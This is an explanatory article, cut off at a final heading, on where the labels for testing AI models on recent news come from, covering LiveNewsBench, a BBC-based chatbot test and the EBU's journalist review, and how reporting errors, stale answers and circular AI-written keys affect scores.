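# Where the facts for testing AI on recent events will come from if news reporting declines

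## How an AI answer about a recent event is marked right or wrong

Researchers test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly by asking them about events in the news. The answer key for such a test contains a label for each question, which is the answer the test's makers recorded as correct. A model's answer is marked by comparing it with the label. Anyone can calculate the label for an arithmetic question, but the label for a question about a recent event depends on somebody having been there or having spoken to someone who was. Today reporters do most of that work.

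### From a vote in Kyiv to a mark

On 17 July 2025 Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, voted to appoint Yulia Svyrydenko as prime minister. The public could not watch, because the parliament does not broadcast its sessions in wartime. The first accounts came from members, several of whom posted on social media that there were 262 votes in favour in the 450-seat chamber. One of them, Yaroslav Zheleznyak, added a photograph of the electronic vote table, which showed 22 votes against and 26 abstentions. Malenko and Hunder (2025) reported this from Kyiv for the news agency Reuters, and the South African news site TimesLIVE (2025) ran almost the same text.

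The vote total had fewer independent sources than the number of headlines suggests. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian parliament appoints Svyrydenko as PM* (2025) gives the same total, but its source is Zheleznyak's Telegram channel, so it repeats an observation that Reuters already had. The notice that the press service of the Verkhovna Rada of Ukraine (2025) published at 18:17 that evening also gives 262 votes, and it adds confirmation because it comes from the institution that counted them.

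The text then has to be stored somewhere. Test makers like to work from a snapshot, a dated copy of web pages that does not change afterwards. A common choice is the Common Crawl News corpus, a free archive of monthly snapshots of the world's news. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had language models turn stored articles into about 50,000 questions for training forecasting models, and used the same method for questions on later events. One example asks who will become Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025, and its label is "Yulia Svyrydenko". The item also names a resolution source, the institution or report that is to decide the question, which in this case is an official announcement by the parliament. However, the method copies each answer word for word from a news article, and this label came from a Guardian live blog.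 The blog and the parliament agree here, but in general a test built this way depends on a reporter having relayed the official result correctly, whatever resolution source the item names.

The last step, marking, also uses a language model. The model judges whether the answer and the label mean the same thing, so "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" counts as "Geoffrey Hinton". Comparing the letters would fail on this item, because Ukrainska Pravda spells the name "Yuliia". Chandak and colleagues found that their two marking models agreed on about 97% of answers, and a manual check found both to be at least 95% accurate. A few marks in a hundred may therefore be wrong even when the label is right.

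### What happened, and what will happen

The Ukrainian item is a forecasting question, meaning that it asks what will happen. Put into the past tense (whom did the parliament appoint on 17 July 2025?), it becomes a truthfulness question, which asks what happened. The label is the same, and nobody could have written it before the vote. The two kinds of question differ only in what information the model may use when it answers. The resolution of a forecasting question, which is the decision on how it came out, depends on the same later fact as the label of a truthfulness question, and so does the payout on a prediction market contract.

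Researchers usually backtest rather than wait for events to happen. They take a model whose training ended before the event and keep later news away from it. Chandak and colleagues gave their models only articles from at least a month before the resolution date. Later news is harder to keep out of live web search, because publishers update old pages and a search engine's ranking can itself reflect what happened later. *OracleProto* (2026), which presents a framework for repeatable forecasting tests, reports a check of 10,000 sampled search results that had passed its date filter. An AI auditor flagged 137 of them, or 1.37%, as containing a fact from after the cutoff, and human reviewers confirmed all 137. A model may read many results for one question. If it read twenty per question and these leaks fell at random, about a quarter of the questions would have at least one.

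Forecasts come as probabilities, so a plain right or wrong will not do. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, averaged over all *N* questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Suppose a model gave Svyrydenko's appointment a probability of 0.8. The parliament appointed her, so the forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, where lower is better. If the vote had failed, it would have scored (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A model that answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25. Squaring the error gives a forecaster a reason to be honest. If the true chance is 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.16 on average, while a forecast of 1 scores 0.20. Chandak and colleagues reverse the scale for open answers, so that higher is better. A correct name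 given with a probability of 0.8 scores 0.96 and a wrong one scores −0.64.

Wrong labels can change the score from this formula a lot. If a model gives a forecast of 0.8 for each of a hundred events and all of them happen, its score is 0.04. If the answer key wrongly marks just five of those events as not having happened, the score rises to 0.07, and the model looks much worse although its forecasts haven't changed.

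### Why a label has to be fresh

A language model learns from text collected by its developer up to a date called the training cutoff. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists cutoffs of October 2023 for GPT-4o-mini, January 2025 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. The vote in Kyiv took place after the first two cutoffs but before the third. The result may well appear many times in GPT-5.2's training data, so naming Svyrydenko correctly would not show that the model can forecast or look something up. Researchers use the term "contamination" when training data contains test questions or their answers. To avoid it, a test needs a fresh label, meaning one about an event after the tested model's cutoff.

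In *VeriTaS* (2026), a fact-checking test that its makers keep updating, models made more errors on claims from after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones. Such a drop in accuracy is not always a sign of contamination, because its size depends heavily on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) compared fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from a set of documents with questions that a language model wrote from the same documents, and the two sets gave very different patterns over time. A simple rewording by a language model was enough to remove the drop from an established coding benchmark.

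A model may also be able to answer a question about a recent event from older facts. A study by He and colleagues used 901 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed between October and December 2025. They asked six models to write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then compared its evidence with the evidence in the human article. Depending on the model, the evidence matched closely on all three similarity measures for 17% to 29% of the claims. One of these was a claim that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. The claim was new, but his year of birth and the minimum age for senators are enough to refute it. When the models checked the claims with web search, they did better on the ones they already had evidence for, by up to 11.34 points on a score that averages performance over the possible verdicts. Calling this contamination stretches the term, because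 a model need not have seen the claim itself. Some of the gap may also exist because such claims are easier for anyone to check. The gap was not statistically significant for two of the six models, including GPT-5.2.

Labels also go out of date. Xinhua's *Ukrainian parliament accepts PM's resignation* (2026) reported that parliament accepted Prime Minister Svyrydenko's resignation on 14 July 2026. Two days later, ABC News' *Ukraine's new prime minister takes office with a hard winter looming* (2026) reported that Serhii Koretskyi had become prime minister. A test that asks who Ukraine's prime minister is, with Svyrydenko as the label, was accurate for about a year and then began marking up-to-date answers wrong.

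How often this happens in practice is the subject of Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benchmarks Age*, a study from the EACL computational linguistics conference. They took five popular benchmarks (standard test sets) of factual knowledge and eight models from 2023 and 2024, most of them small. From each benchmark they kept the time-sensitive questions, those whose correct answer can change, and on 18 and 19 July 2025 they searched the web for the current answers. They then computed three measures over these questions:

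- The Dataset Drift Score is the share of questions on which the benchmark's label differs from the current answer.
- The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share on which a model gives the current answer and the old label marks it wrong.
- The Temporal Alignment Gap is the share of a model's answers that match the current facts, minus the share that match the old labels. A positive gap means that the model is closer to the present world than to the answer key.

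| Benchmark | Year | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate, lowest to highest of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% (doubtful) | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% (doubtful) | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% |

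The gap was positive in 28 of the 40 model-benchmark pairs. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and this old text lowered models' gaps. The gap for Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, fell from 2.67 points without the passage to −12.22 with it.

Two of the published drift scores look like copying errors. The score for BoolQ is 63.78%, but no more than 49% of its answers can be out of date. GPT-4o-mini matched the current answers on 77.78% of the questions and the old labels on 73.33%, so it must have matched both on at least 51%, and on those questions the answer hasn't changed. 63.78% is also the accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5-14B, on BoolQ, and the drift score for Natural Questions equals the same model's accuracy on that benchmark. The scores for the other three benchmarks, which range from 28% to 37%, are safer to rely on.

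The effect of outdated answer labels on a model's total score depends on how many questions have answers that can change over time. Based on figures from Jiang and colleagues, outdated labels lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about 0.4 points on the whole of TriviaQA, where few questions are time-sensitive, and by about 4.5 points on TruthfulQA. A difference of 4.5 points is enough to change the order of two models with similar scores.

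Two early attempts to keep tests current were RealTimeQA (2023), which regularly released about ten new questions taken from quizzes on news websites, and FreshQA (2024), which had fixed questions but updated the answers. Keeping the same questions was a weakness. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro, without internet access, could answer 74.3% of FreshQA's questions, compared with 20.5% of the paper's own, which were generated from recent news articles.

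### Five properties of a good label

A good label is correct, independent of the system under test, timely, drawn from a fair range of events, and open to inspection. Improving one of these qualities can weaken another, and most answer keys are weak on at least one.

The answers used for marking must be correct, which takes more work than it seems. Chandak and colleagues threw out 60% of their machine-written questions and answers as invalid, most often because the article did not clearly settle the question. In the ageing study, human reviewers judged about 90% of the "current" answers to be accurate. Roughly one in ten was therefore wrong, so part of the measured drift probably comes from errors in the new answers rather than from old answers going out of date.

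The same study shows why independence matters. GPT-4o-mini extracted many of the current answers from the search results, and Qwen2.5-14B decided when the search had found enough. Both were also among the eight models tested, and GPT-4o-mini had the highest misleading rate on most of the benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that old labels disadvantage newer models more. That may be true, but a model that helps write the answer key is also more likely to agree with it. A label that relies on AI output in this way is a circular label.

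A label is timely if it becomes available after the training cutoff of the model under test and before a later model has been trained on it. This window can be short. *VeriTaS* gives GPT-5.2's cutoff as 31 August 2025, 45 days after the vote in Kyiv.

A fair range of events is harder to secure, because test makers draw events from existing written sources. Questions from prediction markets lean heavily towards US politics, and each platform also leans towards particular subjects, such as cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket or sport on Kalshi. News coverage is uneven too. For their final test, Chandak and colleagues kept only the 85% of questions that an AI model with web search could answer. This is a sensible way to remove faulty questions, but it also removes questions about real events that had too little coverage online.

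Finally, other people must be able to open the source and check the label against it. When collecting articles, Chandak and colleagues found that Reuters and the Associated Press have barred even Common Crawl, the web archive that many test makers use, from copying their pages. The original Reuters report on Svyrydenko's appointment is therefore probably missing from that archive. A researcher who doubts the label would have to check a reprint or the notice on the parliament's website.

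## LiveNewsBench: questions written from recent newspaper articles

LiveNewsBench tests whether a language model can find recent facts by searching the web. Zhang and colleagues at Columbia University and Barnard College had other models write the questions from recent news, so that the model being tested could not answer from memory. Software does nearly all of the work, but each step uses something an outside party supplies, and a mistake at any step can end up in the label.

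### From a Wikipedia entry to a question

The process starts with Wikipedia's Current Events archive, where volunteers summarise each day's major news and link to reports about it. These volunteers decide which events can enter the test, and their choices lean towards violence and politics. Of the 1,329 questions used in Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026), a later test of newer models, 321 are about armed conflicts and attacks, 279 are about law and crime, and only 17 are about science and technology.

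OpenAI's GPT-4.1 turns each Wikipedia summary into a search query, and the search company Brave returns links to articles. The search covers about 100 approved outlets, from three days before the event to eleven days after it. Zhang and colleagues list 95 outlets, around 60 of them American and none African or South American. The outlets range politically from *Jacobin* to Breitbart, and they include RT and Sputnik, which the Russian state controls, and China's *Global Times*. This range may keep the choice of stories balanced, but it doesn't make any particular figure or name correct. The pipeline also adds the news links that the Wikipedia volunteers cited.

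LiveNewsBench then downloads a snapshot of each article from archiving services such as archive.today, so the label also depends on whoever runs the archive. English Wikipedia decided in February 2026 to remove its almost 700,000 links to archive.today after editors found that the site's operator had altered some stored pages, according to Mitchsavl (2026), in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*. The alterations replaced another name with a blogger's, and nothing suggests that they affected LiveNewsBench.

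GPT-4.1 discards articles about other events, which leaves an average of 5.3 per event. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, reads the rest and writes a question with a short factual answer. The question must combine facts from more than one article. One example question in the instructions is how many payloads two lunar landers carried in total on a SpaceX launch in January 2025 (the answer is 16). GPT-5.1 is also told to avoid answers that may change, such as the number of victims of a disaster, and to skip an event if the articles do not support a good question.

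### Two automatic checks and a human reader

GPT-5.1 then checks its own work twice. First, it answers the question again from the articles without seeing the original answer, and the question is kept only if the two answers agree. Second, it checks the question and answer against a reworded version of the writing rules.

Zhang and colleagues decided against using a different model for the checks because other models often failed to work out the right answer and would have thrown out the hardest questions. But a model that misreads an article once may misread it the same way again.

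One of the three researchers then read questions from November and December 2025 that had passed all the automatic checks, comparing each with its articles and the rules. The researcher could accept or reject a question but not fix it, and stopped after accepting 200. About 15% were rejected, so the researcher must have read about 235.

A researcher from outside the project repeated the review on 100 questions, rejected 19% of them and agreed with the first reader on 92%. Most questions were easy to accept, which raises the agreement rate and makes it less reassuring. Suppose the first reader had rejected 15 of the same 100 questions. For the two to disagree on eight, both must have rejected 13, the first reader alone 2, and the second alone 6. The second reader would then have rejected 6 of the 85 questions that the first accepted, or about 7%. At that rate, the second reader would reject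 about 14 questions in a verified set of 200.

### What the models scored

The release has more than 600 training questions from May to September 2025, 170 tuning questions from October, and 340 test questions from November and December, including the 200 verified ones. Zhang and colleagues ran 13 models on the verified questions, allowing five searches and five page visits per question, and GPT-4.1 marked the answers. The table shows some of their results, followed by Braintrust's from August 2026.

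| Model | Tested by | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | Zhang and colleagues | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Zhang and colleagues | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Zhang and colleagues | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Zhang and colleagues | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Zhang and colleagues | 14.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Braintrust | 50.7% | 84.8% |
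| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Braintrust | 8.1% | 80.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Braintrust | 24.7% | 79.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | Braintrust | 2.8% | 79.2% |

GPT-5.2 got the highest score in the original study, 90%, using OpenAI's search product. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 40% with Anthropic's. A low score can have causes other than failing to find the news. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, wrote its search commands in the wrong format on 44% of the questions.

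Some of the correct answers that models gave without search were good guesses. For example, when asked which US agency carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock, several models named the CIA, apparently because of its history of covert operations.

Guessing is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.6 Terra's 50.7%. When Braintrust ran its test, the events were 8 to 16 months old. Without search, the model answered 64% of the questions about events in May 2025 but only 34% of those about December, as expected if its training data contained more about the earlier events. It answered about 42% of the questions for November and December combined, the months of the original test set, which is roughly twice GPT-5.2's share. However, the two sets of questions differ slightly. Braintrust's 1,329 questions include only 1,129 different ones, and the surplus of exactly 200 suggests that the verified questions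 were included twice.

Questions about the news therefore go stale within a year. Zhang and colleagues have promised new questions and a new verified set every quarter for at least two years, depending on interest. Each update will need newly reported events.

### A correct copy of the articles

The checks show that the answer follows from the articles, but not that the articles are true. Nobody consults a witness, a court file or an official count. If a newspaper gave the wrong name and GPT-5.1 copied it, the question would pass every check, including the human one.

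Using five articles per event may not protect an answer from reporting errors, because each fact in it may come from a single article. Under the instructions given to GPT-5.1, a hard question has to combine different facts, and using several articles to cross-check the same evidence is not enough. If an answer needs two facts and each has a 98% chance of being right, the answer has about a 96% chance, assuming the errors are independent. Several articles may also share a single source, as some reports of the vote in Kyiv did. Some may contain AI-written text, which would make the label partly circular.

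The rules for wording questions remove another safeguard, because they forbid GPT-5.1 from writing "according to the CNN article" or asking about a difference between two reports. This is reasonable, since the model being tested cannot identify which article the question means. But a statement that a newspaper attributed to a police spokesman can then enter the answer key as fact.

At least one LiveNewsBench label is wrong. Forum for Democracy went from three seats to seven in the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, but the label for a question about how many seats the party gained is three. Braintrust noticed the error because every system it tested answered four. It did not trace the cause, but an election-night article with projected results could have led to such a mistake. The human review probably did not include this question, because it covered only events from November and December.

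Changing figures are also a problem, despite the instruction to avoid them. With search, the four models in Braintrust's test averaged 88.1% on sport questions but 74.6% on questions about disasters and accidents. Disaster questions often ask for casualty or damage figures, which change as a story develops, so a model may find a later figure than the one in the answer key.

Zhang and colleagues take the top score of 90% as a sign that few of the questions are faulty. The score shows that a good search system can reproduce at least nine in ten of the labels. But that system relies on much the same press coverage as the model that wrote the questions. If the coverage was wrong, both would probably make the same mistake, and the system's answer would count as correct.

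LiveNewsBench also reports that six models ranked in the same order on all 340 test questions as on the 200 verified ones, and that each model's two scores differed by at most 5.1 points. This is weaker evidence for the automatic checks than it seems, because the 200 verified questions make up most of the 340, and by the stated rejection rate the reader had rejected only about 35 of the rest. Wrong labels also tend to lower the scores of all good models without changing their order.

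### Seven hundred dollars

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the whole release cost $700 to make, or about 62 cents for each of its 1,129 questions. Each question draws on an average of 5.3 articles, so the release used roughly 6,000 articles, at about 12 cents an article. The process includes no payment to the outlets that published them.

The estimate therefore leaves out the cost of reporting the news, such as sending someone to a trial or a flood and having an editor read the copy. In the United States, $700 is less than a week's pay for a typical full-time reporter. Subscribers, advertisers, owners and in some cases governments paid for the 6,000 articles, for reasons unrelated to testing AI. The test makers have no arrangement with them. If an outlet stops covering a subject, the test makers cannot bring the coverage back by spending more on the models that write the questions.

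### How few questions a test needs

A test does not need much news, though. If a model answers a share *a* of *n* questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of those that the test makers might have asked, the usual 95% margin of error is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

For an accuracy of 90% on 200 questions, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.042, or about 4 points either way, so the model's accuracy on all such questions is probably between 86% and 94%. The margin is widest at an accuracy of 50%, where it is about 7 points. Since it shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, halving it takes four times as many questions, or 800.

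Telling two good models apart is harder. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the table is five questions out of 200, which could easily be chance. Braintrust had more questions, so it could detect a smaller difference than a 200-question test can. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 3.66 points higher with the search service You.com than with OpenAI's own search, and the two methods gave different results on 186 questions. These figures imply a margin of error of about 2 points on the lead. With 200 questions, the margin would be about 5 points, larger than the lead itself.

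The formula accounts for chance in which questions are in the test, but not for variation in a model's output from run to run. Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.0% with up to three searches, 60.5% with five and 74.5% with seven, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82.0% with five to 67.0% with seven. Zhang and colleagues say that allowing more searches consistently improves scores, but this is true only when comparing one search with seven, not at every step in between.

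Even so, 200 questions need only about 1,060 articles. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) collected 1.25 million English-language articles from six years of news, mainly from five American outlets. That is about 570 a day, so two days of articles would be enough for a verified set. News reporting could shrink a great deal before LiveNewsBench ran short of questions. The range of events would narrow first, and the margin of error would not reflect this, because an event that no outlet on the list reported cannot be in the sample.

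### Other ways of writing labels from news

Dai and colleagues used news articles to build Daily Oracle, a forecasting test that adds questions every day. A program picks six articles a day, three at random and three on much-covered subjects. A language model writes two yes-or-no and two multiple-choice questions from each, along with the answers. The article's publication date is used as the question's resolution date, which works only if nobody could have known the answer earlier. One sample question asks how many US states the total eclipse of April 2024 will cross, "as reported by February 2024", but astronomers had calculated the path years before.

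Another model call gives each question 0, 1 or 2 points on seven criteria, including whether the answer is correct, and keeps those with at least 13 of the 14 possible points. A question can therefore lose a point for correctness and still be kept. When four people scored a sample of 60 questions, their joint decision to keep or drop a question matched the model's 85% of the time. The four agreed only modestly with one another, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

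OKBench is much cheaper. In *OKBENCH*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4.1 write multiple-choice questions from the past 24 hours of news feeds and then check that the wording is clear. A run on 22 March 2025 produced 2,350 questions for about $4.21, or less than a fifth of a cent each. Human readers found 92% of a sample of 200 questions clear enough. In a separate sample of 100, readers checked only whether each answer matched its article, and every answer did. Recent articles also contain old facts, and one of the questions that readers rejected asked when the boxer George Foreman was born.

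In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used 737 events from the world section of Google News in November 2025 to build a test for detecting fake news. For each event, they gathered what was online three days before the headline, on the day of the headline and three days after. OpenAI's o4-mini then wrote 4,392 claims, about a third true, a third false and a third ambiguous, and human reviewers corrected them against the evidence. In one version of the test, a claim's label depends on what the evidence available at each date could support. The reviewers marked 84% of the claims as ambiguous with only the earliest evidence and 34% with the latest.

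A model can therefore get credit in LiveFact for recognising that the news does not yet settle a question, whereas GPT-5.1's instructions for LiveNewsBench are meant to exclude such questions. LiveFact's reviewers still relied on what Google had found, and their evidence ends three days after the headline, so a newspaper's correction in the second week would come too late to change the label.

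## Public broadcasters as answer key and examiner

LiveNewsBench draws its facts from about a hundred outlets. Two other large tests rely on public broadcasters, which are funded by a fee, a tax or a grant and whose editors work independently of the government. One test takes its labels from BBC articles, and in the other, journalists from 22 broadcasters mark the chatbots' answers.

### Questions from the day's BBC articles

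*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, the researchers collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US and Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per service, in the language of the articles. The chatbots answered the resulting 2,100 questions with web search switched on, usually within a day of the articles' publication.

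Suzgun and colleagues chose the BBC for four reasons. Its regional services employ local journalists who write their own stories instead of translating an English feed. The same editorial standards apply to all of them, so a gap between two languages is less likely to come from careless reporting in one. The BBC also has high public trust, and search engines index it well. Another advantage, which they do not mention, is that BBC Afrique covers events that a list with no African outlet, like the one LiveNewsBench used, could easily miss.

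Each question has five options and asks for one detail, such as a figure, a name or a place. The wrong options imitate common mistakes, such as a nearby number or a quotation attributed to the wrong person. One question asked for the time and place of a Lamborghini crash in the Indian city of Kanpur. Others asked about old facts mentioned in a new article, such as the average US audience of the teen drama *Dawson's Creek*.

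Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the questions, was also one of the six chatbots tested, and it came first. Suzgun and colleagues estimate that this role gave it an advantage of about one point at most, but its lead over Grok 4 was only 0.6 points. The facts come from the BBC, but the model chose which ones to ask about, so the labels are only partly circular.

### What the chatbots scored

| Model | All six services | English | Hindi | English with a false premise |
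|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% | not tested |

Averaged over the six models, accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five languages.

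People who ask a chatbot about the news do not normally give it five possible answers. To see how much the options help, Suzgun and colleagues asked one day's questions in April both with and without them. Over 850 pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to about 70% without them. The drop was about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini, but the models ranked in the same order. Three language models marked the free answers, and all three agreed on 95% of them. No human marked a sample, so a mistake shared by all three models would not show up.

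Switching off web search cost the models 31 to 46 points on the English questions. They still answered 51% to 61% correctly. Some of this is luck, since a random guess is right one time in five. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is:

Score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/5

A score of 57% then means that *k* is about 46%, which is high for questions about the day's news. In the original LiveNewsBench study, where models had to produce the answer themselves, the best model from the earlier table scored 21.5% without search. The BBC test depends less on recent news than its dates suggest, because the options make an informed guess easier and questions about old facts can be answered without any news.

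The last column of the table comes from a smaller experiment. For four days, Gemini 3 Flash also wrote English questions that each contained one false detail. For example, a BBC article, citing the Center for Progressive Reform, reported that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question attributed the figure to the Heritage Foundation. A sixth option let the model being tested answer that it lacked enough information or that none of the options was right.

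Models that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% when the questions contained a false detail. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time, and its score was close to the 17% expected from guessing. Claude noticed 78% of the false details but often chose a wrong option anyway. Grok noticed only 59% but had the highest score because its searches often found the correct facts. With 100 questions per model, the margin of error is 8 to 10 points, so the order of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude could be due to chance.

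Questions of this kind need an especially reliable source. The test treats a detail as false because it differs from the BBC article, so if the article is wrong, the test would penalise a model for a correct answer.

### When Hindi and English sources disagree

All six models did worst in Hindi. They write the language fluently, and Suzgun and colleagues attribute most of the problem to search. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more than any other site, at 3.1% of citations, compared with 2.2% for Aaj Tak, the most cited outlet that publishes mainly in Hindi. The count is incomplete because the two Gemini models return links that don't show which page they lead to. The test also ran on computers in the United States, which may have pushed search results towards English. Part of the gap comes from subject matter rather than language. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport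 and education news, and the models do worse on these topics in every language.

The English sources often gave different details. One question was what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. BBC Hindi had reported 7%, while maritime reports in English gave 10% to 12%. GPT-5 answered 10% and was marked wrong. The question did not ask what the BBC had reported, so the mark is correct only if the BBC's figure is. That figure may be correct, or the sources may count different groups of sailors.

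Such disagreements explain a good part of the Hindi result. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In one category, with 490 answers, the chatbot had found a relevant source whose details differed from the BBC's. The paper's percentages imply that these cases make up about 8% of all Hindi answers and 3% of answers in the other languages. That five-point difference is nearly half of the gap between Hindi and the rest. The sorting is rough, since the three models were unanimous on only 55% of the errors, and in many of the 490 cases the chatbot was simply wrong because its source measured something else.

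The choice of outlet matters more for Hindi labels than for English ones. If the test makers had taken the mariners question from an English trade paper, GPT-5 would have gained the point and a chatbot that had read the Hindi article would have lost it. An answer key built from English sources would also have hidden the problem, because the models and the key would have shared sources. Local reporting in Hindi made the gap measurable. But test makers need a second source for a Hindi label, such as an official count of seafarers, before they can count a different answer as an error.

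### One outlet as the whole answer key

The BBC makes mistakes and rounds numbers, and a test that uses it as the only source repeats both the mistakes and the rounding. The answer marked correct for one question is that 125 million people watched the half-time show at the 2026 Super Bowl. Nielsen, the audience research company, reported an average of 124.9 million for the whole game, and some reports put the show's audience at 128.2 million. The BBC article probably used the figure for the game. Gemini 3 Pro answered 135 million and was marked wrong. Its answer probably was wrong, but none of the five options was 128 million.

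Other labels omitted a qualifier that was in the article. "Less than C$5m" became C$5m, and "more than 34%" became 34%. The BBC wrote that *Dawson's Creek* had averaged "about six million viewers", and Grok calculated 4.95 million from the figures for each season. Suzgun and colleagues marked all such cases literally. They corrected four plainly defective labels and intend to audit the rest more closely. A few bad labels matter most for the best models. Gemini 3 Flash got 4.4% of the questions wrong, so if one label in a hundred were faulty, more than a fifth of its apparent errors could be due to the answer key.

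A test maker can compare reports from several outlets and drop a question if they disagree. With only one outlet, that check isn't possible, though someone can still look for faulty questions by studying the chatbots' wrong answers afterwards, as Suzgun and colleagues did.

Relying on the BBC also means that the score partly reflects whether a chatbot can use the BBC, as well as how well it finds facts. The BBC tells AI companies' crawlers to stay away and has threatened the AI search company Perplexity with legal action for copying its articles. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. A company that respects the BBC's wishes has to find the same facts elsewhere, which puts its chatbot at a disadvantage, though the disadvantage cannot be very large, since Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly. That figure is also some evidence that the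 labels are correct, because for most questions some other source must have carried the same detail, or at least enough to pick the right option.

### Journalists as markers

An answer key with one short answer per question cannot cover everything people ask about the news. "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" has no single short answer, but a reply can still contain false claims, invented quotations or opinions presented as facts. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC used journalists to judge whole replies. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages.

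The EBU and the BBC chose 30 questions from what their audiences had typed into search engines. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted their blocks for the test. In all, 271 journalists marked 2,709 replies, plus 353 replies to extra questions on local and national issues. They did not know which assistant had written a reply, and they judged it by the facts as they stood on the day it was written. There were five criteria:

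- Accuracy: whether the facts are correct and direct quotations match their source.
- Sourcing: whether the sources that the assistant gives support its claims.
- Opinion and fact: whether the reader can tell one from the other.
- Editorialisation: whether the assistant adds a point of view that seems to come from the broadcaster.
- Context: whether a reader who is not an expert gets enough information to understand the answer.

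For each one, the journalist recorded no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". A significant accuracy issue is one that could materially mislead the reader.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the replies, and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common cause of significant issues (31% of replies), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Issues were most common in replies about changing stories. Excluding sourcing issues, 47% of replies about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

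Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant issues in 76% of its replies, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Its poor result came from its sources, which were missing, irrelevant or unsupportive in 72% of its replies. On factual accuracy, Gemini had the lowest share of significant issues, at 14%, compared with 16% for Perplexity, 18% for Copilot and 20% for ChatGPT. Without Gemini, the headline figure of 45% would be about 34%. The 45% includes sourcing problems, so it is not the share of replies that got the news wrong.

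Project teams at each broadcaster checked whether there was clear evidence for each significant issue that a journalist had recorded. This removes unfounded complaints but does not catch errors that the journalist missed. No two journalists marked the same reply independently, so it is unclear how much the results depend on who did the marking.

Checking the replies was also slow. Journalists reported that a single reply could take several hours. Even at one hour each, the 3,062 replies would have taken one full-time journalist nearly two years. By comparison, all of LiveNewsBench cost $700 to make.

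That may be why no further round appears to have come out by early December 2026. When the EBU (2025) published the results, it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It was still using the October 2025 figures at a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures now describe old products. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o during the test, and OpenAI had replaced that model with GPT-5 by the time the EBU published the results.

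### Experts who teach an AI judge

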